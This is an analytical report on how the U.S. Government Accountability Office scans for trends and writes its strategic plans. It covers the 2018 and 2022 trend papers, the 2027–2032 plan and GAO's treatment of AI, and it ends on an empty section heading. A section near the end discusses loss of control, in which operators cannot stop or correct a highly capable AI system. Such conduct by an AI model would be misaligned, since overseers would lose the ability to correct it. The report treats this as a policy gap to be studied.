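# How the U.S. Government Accountability Office Identifies Trends for Its Strategic Plans

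## What the trend papers are and how they developed

The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the federal government on behalf of Congress. About every four years it publishes a strategic plan, which sets out its goals for the years ahead. With each of its 2018 and 2022 plans, it published a volume called "Trends Affecting Government and Society". Each volume is a set of trend papers, which are short essays on developments that GAO expects to affect the country over the next 5 to 15 years, such as the growth of the federal debt or changes in global supply chains. GAO uses the papers, which are not audits of any program, as background when it sets its goals. In October 2026 GAO issued a plan for 2027–2032, which takes a different form.

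### Why an auditor has a strategic plan

GAO dates from 1921 and is part of the legislative branch. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* describes the agency as "the audit, evaluation, and investigative arm of Congress". GAO staff examine how federal agencies spend money and whether programs work, report their findings to lawmakers, and recommend changes. In fiscal year 2026, GAO issued 663 reports and other products, made 1,173 new recommendations, and worked for 93 percent of Congress's full committees. Its senior officials testified 47 times. GAO generally cannot compel Congress or an agency to act on its recommendations, so much of its influence depends on having sound analysis ready when lawmakers take up a subject.

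Most GAO audits begin with a request letter from Congress or a mandate in law (GAO, 2023). If GAO only responded to these requests and mandates, it could do each audit well and still neglect a large problem that no committee had asked about. GAO says it plans in order to keep all its work coordinated around a set of goals over several years.

The practice also has a legal model, the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, which required federal agencies to write strategic plans and report on their results. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* (2026) says the agency plans "in the spirit of" that law. When GAO (2007) published its plan for 2007–2012, it was committed to an update at least every three years. Since 2010, the interval has been four years.

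Two Comptrollers General, as the heads of GAO are called, did much to build up the agency's planning. David Walker led GAO from 1998 to 2008. In an interview that GAO published, his successor, Gene Dodaro, said that planning had been done within individual areas until Walker introduced strategic planning for the whole agency. Dodaro also credited him with strengthening GAO's foresight work. Dodaro kept and extended both.

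Dodaro's term has since ended. Orice Williams Brown became acting Comptroller General on December 30, 2025, and will serve until the president nominates and the Senate confirms a successor from a list that Congress proposes, according to AICPA's conference biography, *Orice Williams Brown*. President Trump has chosen Eric Ueland, deputy director of the White House budget office. Ueland would be auditing an administration he helped run, and he has promised to oversee it, as Heckman and Newhouse (2026) report in *‘I’m not here as a plant.’ Trump’s GAO pick vows to oversee*.

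### Scanning, foresight and the Center

Horizon scanning, which GAO usually calls environmental scanning, is the systematic search for early signs of change that may matter later. People who do it read research, statistics and news well outside their own field, talk to specialists, and note developments that are still small. Strategic foresight is the wider practice of using scanning, trends and scenarios (detailed descriptions of how things might go) to prepare for several possible futures. People practising foresight ask what an organisation would need to have in place in each plausible future, whereas forecasters try to predict the most likely one.

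The 2018 trend paper on the federal debt illustrates the difference. In *Trends Affecting Government and Society*, which accompanied that year's plan, GAO reported that debt held by the public stood at 76 percent of gross domestic product. It projected that, if policy did not change, the debt would pass its historical high of 106 percent within 14 to 22 years. GAO then listed what could upset this projection: interest rates might differ from the Congressional Budget Office's expectations, Congress might not sustain the law's limits on Medicare costs, and a war or a financial crisis, which none of the projections included, might require large new spending. GAO wrote in the foreword that the papers "do not seek to predict the future".

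GAO described foresight as part of its job before it had a unit for it. A 2006 GAO presentation listed four things the agency does for Congress: oversight, insight, foresight and adjudication (rulings on disputed federal contracts, and legal opinions). It described foresight as "examining the role of government", which is much vaguer than the later usage. By 2018, GAO's forward-looking work included models of the long-term budget, technology assessments (reports for Congress on what a technology can do, its risks and the policy options), and forums at which the Comptroller General brought experts together on emerging issues.

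In 2018, under Dodaro, GAO set up the Center for Strategic Foresight to identify major emerging issues. In Business of Government's *Conversations with Leaders*, Dodaro described the Center and his ten-year succession plan for senior executives as part of preparing the agency for the years after his term. He added that GAO's strategic planning starts with Congress and with understanding its issues. Because GAO's planning already served Congress when the Center was created, the Center's scanning has to be useful to Congress too.

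The Center shares an office with the people who write the strategic plan. Stephen Sanford directs the Center and is also managing director of GAO's Strategic Planning and External Liaison team, which handles relations with other audit bodies in the United States and abroad. He joined the agency in 2009 and has led efforts to develop three of its strategic plans, according to GAO's staff biography, *Stephen Sanford*. The office is older than the Center, and Helen Hsing was running it when the 2010 plan came out, according to Federal News Network's *GAO releases five year strategic plan* (2010). Because one person is responsible for both the scanning and the plan, the Center's findings can easily reach the plan. The Center is therefore not an independent research group, since its director is responsible for the document its findings are meant to inform.

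To broaden its perspective, the Center takes advice from fellows, who are experts from outside GAO. GAO consulted them, among others, when choosing the trends for 2022.

### From themes to separate volumes

Before 2018, GAO discussed trends within the strategic plan itself. Roll Call's *GAO Releases Blueprint For Federal Operations* (2007) called the 2007–2012 plan "the 185-page memo on how the U.S. government should operate". GAO wrote in its summary that Congress and the nation faced a large and growing fiscal imbalance and increasing concern about health care, and that the plan included work to meet the requests it anticipated on these subjects. Expected trends therefore already shaped the plan, but readers had to find them among the goals. The 2010 plan and the 2014–2019 plan, which replaced it in February 2014, were also single documents, and they listed a few broad themes, including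 fiscal sustainability, alongside the goals. The framework in GAO's annual performance plans still shows "major themes that could potentially affect our work".

On February 22, 2018, GAO published its plan for 2018–2023 in three parts, with a separate volume for the trends that contained eight papers of about four pages each. GAO published the next plan on March 15, 2022, again in three parts, with twelve trend papers. *Trends Affecting Government and Society* (2022) covered about the same time horizon as the earlier volume, which looked 5 and 15 years ahead. The two sets of papers, matched by subject, compare as follows.

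| Eight trend areas, 2018 | Twelve trends, 2022 |
|---|---|
| Domestic and global security | National security threats, global and domestic |
| Fiscal outlook and the debt | Fiscal sustainability and debt |
| Economics and trade | Global supply chains |
| Jobs and education | Changes in how and where people work; online learning and technology in education |
| Demographics and society | Racial and ethnic disparities |
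| Science and technology | Science and technology in an innovation economy; security in a digital world; health technologies; the space environment |
| Government and governance | (no paper of its own) |
| Environment and sustainability | Sustainable development |
| (no paper of its own) | Preparing for catastrophic biological incidents |

The 2018 headings are broad fields, and almost any federal program would fit under one of them. Several of the 2022 papers address much narrower questions. The pandemic probably explains part of the change, because supply chains, remote work, online schooling and biological incidents had all become urgent between the two editions. Technology also takes up far more of the 2022 list. The 2018 volume covered five emerging technologies and scientific advances in a single paper.

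A drawback of the narrower subjects is that no paper in the 2022 set is mainly about the growing complexity of governance, meaning the complicated relationships through which public programs now operate. A 2018 paper covered that subject, which lies close to the centre of what GAO audits.

### How the three volumes fit together

In both editions, the main volume, "Goals and Objectives", sets out GAO's long-term strategy. The second volume, "Key Efforts", lists its near-term priorities, and the third contains the trend papers. On its page for the 2018 volume, GAO calls the development of trends "a major component of GAO's foresight activities".

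The first two volumes arrange the 2022 plan as a hierarchy with four goals at the top. GAO (2022) summarises these goals as ensuring the well-being and financial security of Americans, addressing national security threats, transforming the federal government, and maximizing GAO's own value as an agency. The goals contain 22 strategic objectives, the objectives contain performance goals, and each performance goal contains a handful of key efforts, which are the actual lines of work.

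GAO's *Key Efforts 2022-2027* includes entries specific enough for an auditor to plan a job from. For example, the first goal, on well-being, includes an objective on the health needs of an aging and diverse population. One performance goal under that objective is to evaluate federal public health programs. Its key efforts include a study of how the COVID-19 pandemic affected health care delivery, hospital capacity and the medical supply chain, with lessons for the next emergency.

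The trend papers are separate from the plan's hierarchy of goals and efforts. In its foreword to the Key Efforts, GAO explains how each key effort supports a performance goal and each performance goal supports an objective, then refers the reader to the trend papers "that accompany this plan". GAO says the papers give the plan "context". The paper on global supply chains, for example, is clearly related to a study of medical supplies, but the study does not fall under it in the hierarchy. Because the papers are separate, GAO is free to write about developments that no committee has yet asked it to audit, but the influence of any one paper on later work is hard to trace.

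The two kinds of volume also go out of date at different rates. GAO said in 2022 that it would review the Key Efforts periodically during the life of the plan, because outside events may change its priorities from year to year. In 2018, it had similarly said that it expected to update the trends "as appropriate" in later years.

### The plan for 2027–2032

GAO issued its current plan, GAO-27-900655, on October 15, 2026, according to its own press release, which was carried by Targeted News Service and describes the plan as issued "today". *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026) puts the release on Friday, which was October 16. October 15 is the better date because it comes from GAO itself. A delay in posting the plan online would explain the later date.

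The plan has three goals, down from four in the last plan, according to Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Has a Six-Year Plan to Fix Government* (2026): to provide Congress with independent analysis, to improve the performance and accountability of the federal government, and to strengthen GAO's own capabilities. Bureaucracy Times is a small news site and weak evidence for the count, but the count is consistent with what Will reports of the plan's contents, from technology assessments for Congress to faster hiring of specialists at GAO.

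If the count is right, GAO has dropped one goal and reorganized the others. Two of the four goals in 2022 named policy fields, the well-being of Americans and national security. The new goals describe what GAO does and for whom, and group fields such as health care, cybersecurity and national security under these broader headings. Only the goal about GAO itself is largely unchanged.

Sanford confirmed the emphasis on brevity in an interview for Federal News Network's *A new GAO strategic plan looks at the capabilities Congress will need* (2026): "We put a big emphasis on being clear and concise." This is a change of approach from the 185 pages of 2007 and the three volumes of 2018 and 2022.

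GAO also seems to have moved its trends back into the plan's main text, where they were before 2018. Press accounts treat the plan as one document and mention no companion volume of trend papers, although they do not rule one out. The plan itself contains the kind of statements that once filled those papers. Will quotes GAO's expectation that "emerging technology will reshape jobs and employment" and a passage on the privacy and security questions that arise as digital systems produce and consume more data. A sentence or two in a plan leaves much less room than a four-page paper to explain what is uncertain about a trend.

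## How GAO finds a trend and writes it up

The 2022 trend papers are still the fullest example of GAO's method, but GAO has published little about how it made them. The volume's table of contents lists no methodology section, although GAO's audit reports normally have one. GAO describes the process in a few sentences of the foreword, and its officials have added some detail in interviews and at public events. The dates in the volume's endnotes also help in working out how GAO made the papers.

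### From scanning to publication

The process starts with environmental scanning. In the 2022 foreword, GAO refers to the Center's "ongoing environmental scanning systems", but it has not said what the staff read, how often they review it, or how they record a possible trend. The 2023 paper on how GAO picks audit topics each year gives a partial picture. Staff go through pending requests from Congress, mandates in law, and recent reports that may need a follow-up. They talk to committees about their priorities, take part in wider foresight analysis, and search the media for emerging topics. Staff who cover tribal affairs also note concerns they hear directly from Tribes and at tribal conferences. GAO uses this routine to select audits, but it probably also supplies much of the material for the trend papers.

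GAO used the basic method before the Center existed. In a 2006 speech that GAO published, the Comptroller General said the agency's trends came from an environmental scan with input from its employees and from outsiders, including the futurists Alvin Toffler and Edie Weiner.

GAO's subject experts did the research for the 2022 edition. Sanford told Federal News Network in 2022 that these experts are continually in touch with Congress, so they already know a good deal about what worries lawmakers. GAO has not said how many people worked on each paper or how they searched the literature.

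GAO also consulted people outside the agency, including the Center's fellows. At GAO's centennial event, Dodaro said he wanted the plan to produce a "shared agenda" of subjects that GAO, Congress and the outside experts all consider important, according to GAO's transcript (2021). GAO has not disclosed what each expert proposed or which proposals it turned down.

At the same event, William Bonvillian, an MIT lecturer and member of one of GAO's advisory councils, said that the United States was beginning to develop an industrial strategy, in which the government supports later stages of innovation as well as research. A few months later, GAO wrote in its paper on the innovation economy that "a national innovation and industrial strategy" might help coordinate federal efforts. Many people in Washington were discussing industrial strategy at the time, so GAO may not have taken the idea from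 Bonvillian.

GAO has said less about how it selects trends than about the other steps. In the foreword, it says that the 12 trends "reflect the breadth and scope of GAO's work across the federal government". Sanford told Federal News Network that a trend should also cut across many programs and agencies. This criterion suits GAO's legal authority to start some audits without a request from Congress, which it typically uses for issues that span several committees.

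GAO has not published the long list of candidates, any scores, or the names of the people who made the final choice. It also has not explained why it chose twelve trends in 2022 after choosing eight in 2018. Outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether GAO rejected a paper on housing or migration or never considered one.

According to the endnotes, GAO's staff consulted one source in April 2021, others in June and November, and another on February 17, 2022. The paper on national security mentions the war in Ukraine, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion on February 24. GAO was therefore almost certainly still editing that paper less than three weeks before it published the volume on March 15. The work took nearly eleven months, and possibly longer.

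It is unclear whether anyone outside GAO commented on the drafts. In an ordinary audit, GAO sends its draft to the agency concerned and prints the agency's response. A trend paper is not an audit of any agency, so no one has the same claim to reply. An online forum's copy of GAO's 2022 press release, *From Preparing for Biological Incidents, to Global and Domestic Threats*, ends with an address for comments on the papers, but the person who posted it may have added that line, and the papers had already been published.

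### The parts of a trend paper

Each 2022 paper fills two facing pages and has the same four parts, which correspond closely to the headings GAO used in 2018.

| Part of a 2022 paper | What GAO puts in it | Nearest 2018 heading |
|---|---|---|
| Current trend | A short account of what is changing and why | Where are we? |
| Key facts | Statistics and recent events | What do we know? |
| Drivers of uncertainty | Open questions that could change how the trend develops | Key uncertainties |
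| Implications | What policymakers, and sometimes companies or the public, may have to deal with | Implications |

The editions differ mainly in how much GAO explains. In 2018, GAO opened each paper with a one-page graphic summary and then set out its reasoning in prose. In the 2018 paper on security, for example, GAO explained why the armed forces would struggle to both fight insurgencies for decades and stay ready for a larger war, and why an aging nuclear arsenal would make the budget problem worse. In 2022, GAO relied on bullet points, boxes and icons. A congressional aide can read a 2022 paper in a few minutes, but GAO often leaves out the argument for a claim.

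GAO said in 2018 that it had reviewed its "key assumptions" before exploring the uncertainties. Neither edition has a heading for assumptions, and readers have to infer most of them.

The 2022 papers cover a near term of five years, which matches the life of the plan, and a longer term of 10 to 15 years, which ends between 2032 and 2037. However, GAO does not sort the uncertainties or implications by time range, so a reader usually cannot tell whether GAO expects a problem in 2025 or in 2035. A few figures have their own dates, and some fall well outside both ranges. One is the projection that, without action, federal debt held by the public will pass 200 percent of gross domestic product by 2048.

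GAO says in the foreword, as it did in 2018, that the trends are not predictions. In the 2022 interview, Sanford called prediction "a fool's errand". He said the trends reflect the oversight questions GAO expects from Congress and help the agency decide which specialists to hire.

### The paper on global supply chains

GAO opens the paper's current trend section by explaining how a global supply chain forms. A company splits its product into components and decides where to make each one based on labor costs, infrastructure and the host government's investment and tax policies. As more companies did this, trade shifted from raw commodities and finished goods toward intermediate goods and services. GAO then gives reasons for the slowing growth of these chains, including higher wages in China and cheaper production at home through automation and 3-D printing. The pandemic added the worry that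 a country might run short of essential goods, especially if it depends on a single region or supplier.

Three of the key facts are statistics from outside organisations:

- About 75 percent of supply chain executives, representing 628 companies, reported disruptions in 2020 because of COVID-19. The figure comes from the Institute for Supply Management, a professional association.
- In late 2019, tariffs and other distorting measures affected 40 percent of global trade, and the share was rising. GAO took this from the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company.
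- The value of international trade fell by about 8 percent in 2020, according to an estimate by the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development.

These figures support the claim that supply chains were under strain, but they are weaker evidence of how serious it was. An executive whose shipment arrived a week late and one whose factory closed would both count towards the 75 percent. GAO does not say which measures other than tariffs count as distorting, so the 40 percent is hard to interpret. The paper is meant to look 15 years ahead, but all three figures were more than a year old when GAO published them.

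Readers can at least trace these three figures. The volume has only 19 endnotes for twelve papers, and five of the papers have none, including those on national security and the federal debt. In these papers GAO often names a source in the text, such as the FBI or the Congressional Budget Office, but it gives no source for many statements. For example, the supply chain paper cites no source for its statement that microchip shortages forced General Motors and Ford to cut production in three states in early 2021.

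The drivers of uncertainty vary in quality. GAO asks how willing companies will be to use technologies like 3-D printing to produce closer to home. This is an open question, and the answer would change how much the United States depends on imports. GAO also notes that governments may offer companies incentives to shorten their supply chains, or force them to. Finally, it warns that tension between the United States and China may raise costs, because companies have to keep larger stocks or find other suppliers to avoid tariffs. This is closer to a consequence of the trend than to an open question about it.

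GAO presents the implications as a trade-off. Global supply chains can lower prices, broaden economic growth and strengthen relations between countries, but in a crisis they can also cause shortages or weaken national defense. GAO expects countries to value resilience more and many companies to diversify their suppliers. It does not estimate how much the added resilience would cost.

### How other scanning methods differ

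GAO's 2022 papers are the product of scanning and trend analysis, and they contain no scenarios.

The *Futures Toolkit*, a manual from the UK's Government Office for Science, includes steps that come after scanning. In driver mapping, participants sort the forces behind a policy question by importance and uncertainty. They can then build scenarios around the forces that rank high on both, and test a policy against each scenario.

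GAO could do this with two drivers from its supply chain paper: whether governments push companies to produce at home, and whether companies adopt technologies that make local production cheap. Combining the possible answers gives four futures. In one, governments push hard but the technology doesn't make local production cheap. Companies then build conventional factories at high cost, and Congress might ask GAO to audit the subsidies. In another, the technology succeeds without a push from governments, and lawmakers might worry more about jobs in ports and shipping. GAO could then check whether it had the staff and planned work to handle all four.

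INTOSAI, the worldwide association of national audit bodies, suggests a similar test for single audits. In a draft guide on using a report about global trends, it recommends that auditors check whether the trends would substantially affect their recommendations (INTOSAI, 2025). GAO's papers describe the trends but do not include such a check on GAO's own plan, though GAO may do this internally.

Cost may be one reason GAO stops where it does. An article in the INTOSAI Journal cites GAO as a good example of foresight in an audit body and lists money and staff training among the obstacles auditors face. In the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Interview with Stephen Sanford, Director, GAO Center for Strategic Foresight* (2020), Sanford said he was always thinking about how to do more with limited resources.

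GAO is still unusual in the US government for keeping foresight and planning in one office. The IBM Center reports that the White House budget office sees foresight as something to build into planning, but Sanford told Federal News Network that he knew of few other federal agencies that house the two together.

### Objections to the method

GAO picks trends to reflect the breadth of its existing work, so it could miss trends that fall outside that work. Its experts specialise in federal programs, and it may have no expert on a development that no program deals with yet. GAO's audits reach almost every part of the government, which reduces this risk, and the fellows add an outside view. GAO also looks for new technologies separately. Its *On the Horizon* (2026) covers brain implants and the removal of space debris, among other subjects.

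The pandemic points to a different weakness, in how GAO ranked subjects it already knew about. Sanford said in 2022 that almost any futurist of recent decades would have put pandemic flu among their top five concerns, and GAO had audited preparations for a pandemic well before 2018. Yet GAO did not devote a paper to biological threats until 2022, two years after COVID-19 arrived.

Recent events also strongly influenced the 2022 edition, in which nine of the twelve papers discuss COVID-19. Tom Temin of Federal News Network asked Sanford how GAO made sure it was not just projecting the last five years forward. Sanford's reply did not include any step that corrects for recent events. Some of the attention to COVID-19 was reasonable, since the pandemic changed work, schooling and trade. But without the list of rejected candidates, no one can check what it displaced.

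Another complaint is that nobody can score the papers for accuracy. In 2022, GAO wrote that it was uncertain whether NASA could meet its goal of landing astronauts on the moon in 2025. NASA missed the goal, so the doubt was justified, but the statement would have been equally true if NASA had succeeded. GAO never said whether it thought the chance was 5 percent or 50 percent. Some statements in the 2027–2032 plan are even harder to test. Will quotes GAO's expectation that innovations in technology and science "will continue to affect every policy area", and it is hard to imagine how that could be wrong.

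In its papers, GAO mostly describes what could happen and seldom estimates how likely it is. When the papers do include a checkable forecast, it often comes from another organisation, such as the World Economic Forum's estimate that automation could displace 85 million jobs and create 97 million by 2025.

GAO has good reasons to be careful about forecasting. Many of its drivers of uncertainty depend on what Congress will do, such as whether lawmakers will pass new policies on racial disparities in housing. To put a probability on that, GAO would have to publicly predict the votes of the people it works for, and one party or the other would probably object. GAO may also have to audit a program whose future it has written about. If it had forecast that the program would fail, the agency in charge could say that GAO had prejudged it.

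This argument is more convincing for political questions than for questions about technology or the economy, where GAO could give estimates that assume no change in policy. GAO already does this for the federal debt, and few people take its projections as a guess about how Congress will vote. The argument also doesn't rule out scenarios, which need no probabilities, although GAO would have to word them carefully so that nobody could quote the worst one as its forecast.

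GAO will also take positions in the trend papers when it can rely on earlier work. In the 2022 paper on the debt, it says Congress "should consider alternative approaches to the debt limit", which is more politically sensitive than an estimate of how many companies will move production home.

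## What the plans say about science, technology and AI

GAO has discussed artificial intelligence (AI) in each of its last three strategic plans, but in a different place each time. In 2018, AI was one of five emerging technologies in a single paper on science. In 2022, it had no paper of its own but appeared in six of the twelve papers. In the October 2026 plan, it is near the top, and GAO's *Performance*, a web page that summarises the plan, lists the rise of AI ahead of fiscal pressures and threats to national security.

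### Five emerging technologies in 2018

In its 2018 paper on science and technology, GAO described five fields that could transform society, along with benefits and problems of each.

| Technology | Possible benefit | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Genome editing (deliberate changes to genetic material) | Preventing or curing disease | Unforeseen genetic changes in the population; people enhancing their strength or mental capacity |
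| AI and automation | Machines that can do more sophisticated tasks | Lost jobs, and too few workers with the new skills |
| Quantum information science (using the behavior of atoms or molecules to process information) | Far better gathering, processing and transmission of information | Weaker security for blockchain as quantum computing develops |
| Brain-computer interfaces and augmented reality (digital images laid over a view of the real world) | Compensating for lost sight or hearing | Irreversible changes to the brain; less privacy of thought |
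| Cryptocurrencies and blockchain (the public ledger that verifies their transactions) | Cheaper and anonymous payments | Money laundering that is harder to detect; unforeseen effects on taxation |

The material on AI is mostly about work. GAO expected smarter machines to take over some tasks and create demand for workers with very different skills. Under the heading for uncertainties, it wrote that uses of specialised AI would grow, but that AI with broad, human-level intelligence was "not expected to occur in the next 20 years". This is a prediction, despite GAO's disclaimer in the foreword. GAO gave no source for it, so a reader could not tell whether it came from a survey of researchers or from a few people GAO had consulted.

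GAO drew few conclusions about AI policy in this paper and focused instead on federal research as a whole. Its examples of technologies with unresolved ethical problems were genome editing and brain-computer interfaces. Federal spending on research and development had peaked at about $147 billion in fiscal year 2010 and had become less steady since, while some forecasters expected China to outspend the United States by the early to mid-2020s. GAO concluded that the government needed to coordinate its research spending and check its results.

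GAO said more about AI's effects in its 2018 paper on jobs and education. It cited a study it had found through the National Intelligence Council, which links the intelligence agencies with policymakers. The study projected that automation and AI could replace 45 percent of the activities people are paid to do, including some of the work of highly paid people. An activity is only part of a job, so the figure does not mean that 45 percent of workers would lose their jobs.

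GAO noted that earlier technologies had first reduced employment and later raised it. It said the net effect this time was uncertain for workers from drivers to physicians and senior executives. It also said that fear of job losses might lead to calls to slow the technology down, and that some companies might then move abroad.

In the 2018 security paper, GAO treated AI as a danger if adversaries used it. It grouped AI with synthetic biology and genome editing as a source of new threats, and said officials would have to reassess national and international law to counter misuse. Across the three papers, GAO mentioned AI about a dozen times.

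### The innovation economy in 2022

By 2022 GAO had stopped listing individual technologies. Apart from AI, two of the fields from 2018 reappear in other papers. GAO reports in the health paper that genome editing is starting to yield treatments for conditions such as sickle cell disease, and in the digital security paper it mentions cryptocurrency as a way to move illicit money. GAO does not mention quantum information science anywhere in the volume.

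The 2022 paper "Science, Technology, and the Innovation Economy" covers what a country needs to invent new technologies and build industries on them. GAO argues that the United States led the world for much of the 20th century and is still one of the best places to start an innovative company, but that it now faces much stronger competition and has lost a good deal of its advanced manufacturing. In some industries, engineers make advances by working on the manufacturing process, so a country that gives up its factories may also miss out on later advances.

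In 2022, GAO continued an argument about research spending that it had begun in 2018. The public share of US research investment was falling while the private share grew, and the country's share of global research investment was shrinking. The framework for turning federally funded research into commercial products had not changed since the 1980s. In 2018 GAO had mainly asked for better coordination and evaluation, but in 2022 it called more directly for money, writing that policymakers may need to reverse the decline in public investment.

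It is unclear which software and biotechnology inventions qualify for patents in the United States. This puts investors at risk, because a competitor may be free to copy a product they paid to develop. GAO suggests clarifying the rules for biotechnology. It also asks who will control global technical standards as China takes a larger role in setting them.

GAO's treatment of skilled workers is less balanced in 2022 than it was in 2018. In its 2018 paper, GAO reported that some analysts had found the country had enough workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, while others had found it was training too few. In 2022, GAO mentions concerns about a shortage of skilled technical workers but leaves out the opposing view.

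The new subject in the 2022 paper is market power. By GAO's analysis, the five largest technology companies were worth $7 trillion in March 2021, more than 20 percent of the value of the 500 largest listed US companies. GAO wrote that the technology companies' dominance can make it hard for smaller competitors to succeed, and that policymakers may need to rethink competition policy.

The paper mentions AI once, when GAO says the United States has lost much of its ability to manufacture the technologies that result from innovations such as AI, biotechnology and semiconductors. This describes semiconductors well, but much of AI is software, which needs no factory. U.S. companies went on to build most of the leading AI models even though the country depended on foreign factories for advanced chips.

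### AI in six of the twelve papers

GAO mentions AI 16 times in the 2022 papers, not counting the list of abbreviations.

| 2022 paper | Mentions | What GAO says about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Health technologies | 8 | It can speed up drug development, relieve staff and save resources, but it raises privacy concerns, and doubts about safety and data quality could limit its use |
| National security | 2 | Adversaries are weaponizing it, and the country is not sufficiently prepared for threats from it |
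| Security in a digital world | 2 | It makes false content easier to spread, and it is uncertain how fast it will advance and come into wide illicit use |
| How and where people work | 2 | It may speed up changes in the nature of work, but the extent of those changes is unknown |
| Innovation economy | 1 | The country has lost capability to manufacture the technologies that result from it |
| Online learning | 1 | The quality of systems that tailor assignments to each student varies and is not well understood |

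The total is only slightly higher than in 2018, although GAO spread the mentions over twice as many papers. The count is a rough measure of attention. For example, five of the eight mentions in the health paper come from one box of bullet points.

The health paper is the only one in which GAO describes both benefits and drawbacks of AI. GAO says AI helped researchers develop treatments for COVID-19 and could free doctors and nurses for more complex tasks. It also asks whether AI tools can be scaled up across different places and groups of patients. GAO says AI could save money, but it notes elsewhere in the paper that medical advances generally raise total health spending, and it does not explain why AI would be an exception.

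The other papers cover the subject in less depth. On national security, GAO is concerned with the "gray zone", meaning hostile acts that stop short of armed conflict, and lists AI as one of several tools for such acts. On digital security, it notes that people can use deepfakes (fabricated but realistic video or audio) for exploitation and disinformation. On work, it explains that the pandemic gave employers new reasons to automate: to reduce crowding in workplaces, meet surges in demand, and provide the contactless service customers wanted.

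Because GAO spread AI over six papers, a congressional aide who works on health could find the relevant points without reading about weapons. But GAO had no single paper for the questions common to all these fields, such as who is responsible when an AI system makes a mistake, or what happens if a few companies supply the same system to hospitals, schools and the military. In 2022 AI met Sanford's criterion of cutting across many programs and agencies at least as well as the space environment, which got its own paper.

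The list of abbreviations for GAO's 2022 Key Efforts includes AI, so at least some of the agency's near-term plans involved it.

### AI as a subject for audit in the current plan

In its plan for 2027–2032, GAO treats AI as a general cause of change. It expects innovations "increasingly driven by artificial intelligence" to affect every policy area, according to a passage that Will quotes. In 2022, by contrast, GAO described AI field by field.

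The plan also turns AI into work for auditors. According to Will, GAO intends to:

- assess how AI is used and overseen, including its risks, the country's international competitiveness, and whether AI policies and regulatory frameworks are effective;
- examine how the federal government deals with the national security implications of AI, including adversarial use, autonomous systems, and the integrity of decisions made with AI;
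- help Congress anticipate trends in science and technology, AI among them, partly through technology assessments.

The clearest change is in the objective on regulation. GAO wrote about regulating new technology in general terms in the earlier volumes. In the health paper, for instance, it said that technologies change quickly and may not fit rules that evolve slowly. GAO now plans to judge whether rules for AI are working, which auditors can do by comparing what a rule requires with what agencies and companies have done. It also now explicitly links AI to competitiveness, the main theme of the 2022 innovation paper.

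The objectives on national security are harder to interpret. "Adversarial use" presumably means use by hostile states or groups, which GAO had discussed in 2018 and 2022. "Autonomous systems" could cover anything from drones to software that carries out long tasks without supervision. The point about integrity is new and concerns whether officials can rely on a decision that an AI system helped to make.

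GAO will need specialists for this work. According to Will, the agency wants to streamline hiring in AI, data science and cybersecurity. But its own IT unit has lost many staff, and GAO reported a new-hire rate of 64 percent for fiscal year 2026, below its target of 80 percent.

### Risks from highly capable AI

Some AI researchers worry about loss of control, in which operators cannot stop or correct a highly capable AI system that is pursuing aims they did not intend. GAO does not mention this risk in its 2018 or 2022 trend papers. The dangers it describes are people misusing AI, job losses, and tools that work badly.

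The omission in 2018 followed from GAO's forecast that human-level AI was more than 20 years away, which put it beyond the papers' 15-year horizon. This reasoning has a gap, because an AI system could become hard to control without matching humans at everything. It might only need to be able to write software and act on its own over a computer network. GAO dropped the forecast in 2022 and did not replace it.

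GAO could answer that it chose trends to reflect its existing work, and that hardly any federal program dealt with loss of control in early 2022. But that edition included a full paper on one kind of unlikely disaster, catastrophic biological incidents, in which GAO pointed to limited funding for "high-consequence, lower-probability events". It also warned that advances in bioengineering could help someone develop a bioweapon, but did not ask whether AI might make that easier.

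Loss of control over AI would be harder to leave out now. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. None of the passages Will quotes from the 2027–2032 plan names loss of control. The objectives to evaluate AI's "associated risks" and on autonomous systems are both broad enough to include it, but GAO could meet them without studying it.

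### The 2022 papers in hindsight

GAO published the 2022 papers eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made generative AI (systems that create text, images, audio or video) widely known. GAO had also said it was not making predictions, so it would be unfair to fault the papers for missing a particular product, but they can be judged on whether GAO's open questions directed readers to what later mattered.

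In its 2022 paper on digital security, GAO wrote that it was uncertain how fast AI would advance "and become widely used for illicit purposes". By November 2026, GAO had partly answered that question in *AI and Cybersecurity: Technologies Can Magnify Cyberattacks and Enhance Cyber Defense*. The answer is partial because the 2022 paper was also about disinformation, extremism and other online crime, and because a finding that AI can magnify attacks does not show how many criminals use it.

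GAO had therefore picked a good question but gave readers little help in following it. It could have named signs to watch for, such as the cost of a convincing deepfake or the first AI model able to write working malicious code. Some evidence was already available from GPT-3, a model that writes fluent text, which OpenAI had offered to developers since 2020. GAO did mention synthetic media and the use of algorithms to create news, so it had seen that machines would produce false content as well as spread it. But it missed that a single general-purpose system would soon be able to write an essay, a computer program or a fraudulent email.

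The 2018 forecast about human-level AI has a similar weakness. It covers the 20 years to 2038, so it could still prove right, but it looks much less certain than it did. GAO divided AI into specialised systems, which it expected to spread, and human-level intelligence, which it considered far off. The systems that spread fastest after 2022 were general-purpose models, which fit neither category because they do some work as well as experts and other work badly. A reader who relied on GAO's categories would not have expected them.

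In its 2022 paper on work, GAO wrote that by 2025 automation could displace 85 million jobs while creating 97 million new ones that require different skills. An endnote cites *The Future of Jobs Report 2020* by the World Economic Forum, a Swiss foundation best known for its annual meeting in Davos. The Forum's estimate covered 26 economies and rested largely on a survey in which large companies described their own plans. GAO did not say which countries the figures covered, although its paper was about work in the United States, where only about 150 million people had jobs in 2021.

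No one has counted the jobs that automation displaced across those 26 economies, so the estimate cannot be checked directly. US payrolls grew by more than 15 million between the end of 2020 and the end of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This is only weak support for the Forum's expectation that new jobs would outnumber lost ones, because much of the growth was recovery from the pandemic, and a net figure does not show how many jobs were lost or whether automation was the cause.

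The Forum's next estimate, in *The Future of Jobs Report 2025*, was that 170 million jobs would appear and 92 million would disappear by 2030. These numbers cover a larger group of workers and include the effects of aging populations, trade conflict and the shift to cleaner energy as well as technology. The increase from the earlier 85 million to 92 million therefore does not show whether automation has sped up. In the passages that Will quotes from the new plan, GAO still expects technology to reshape employment but gives no figure for how many jobs could be affected.

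## How the trends reach Congress and GAO's own work

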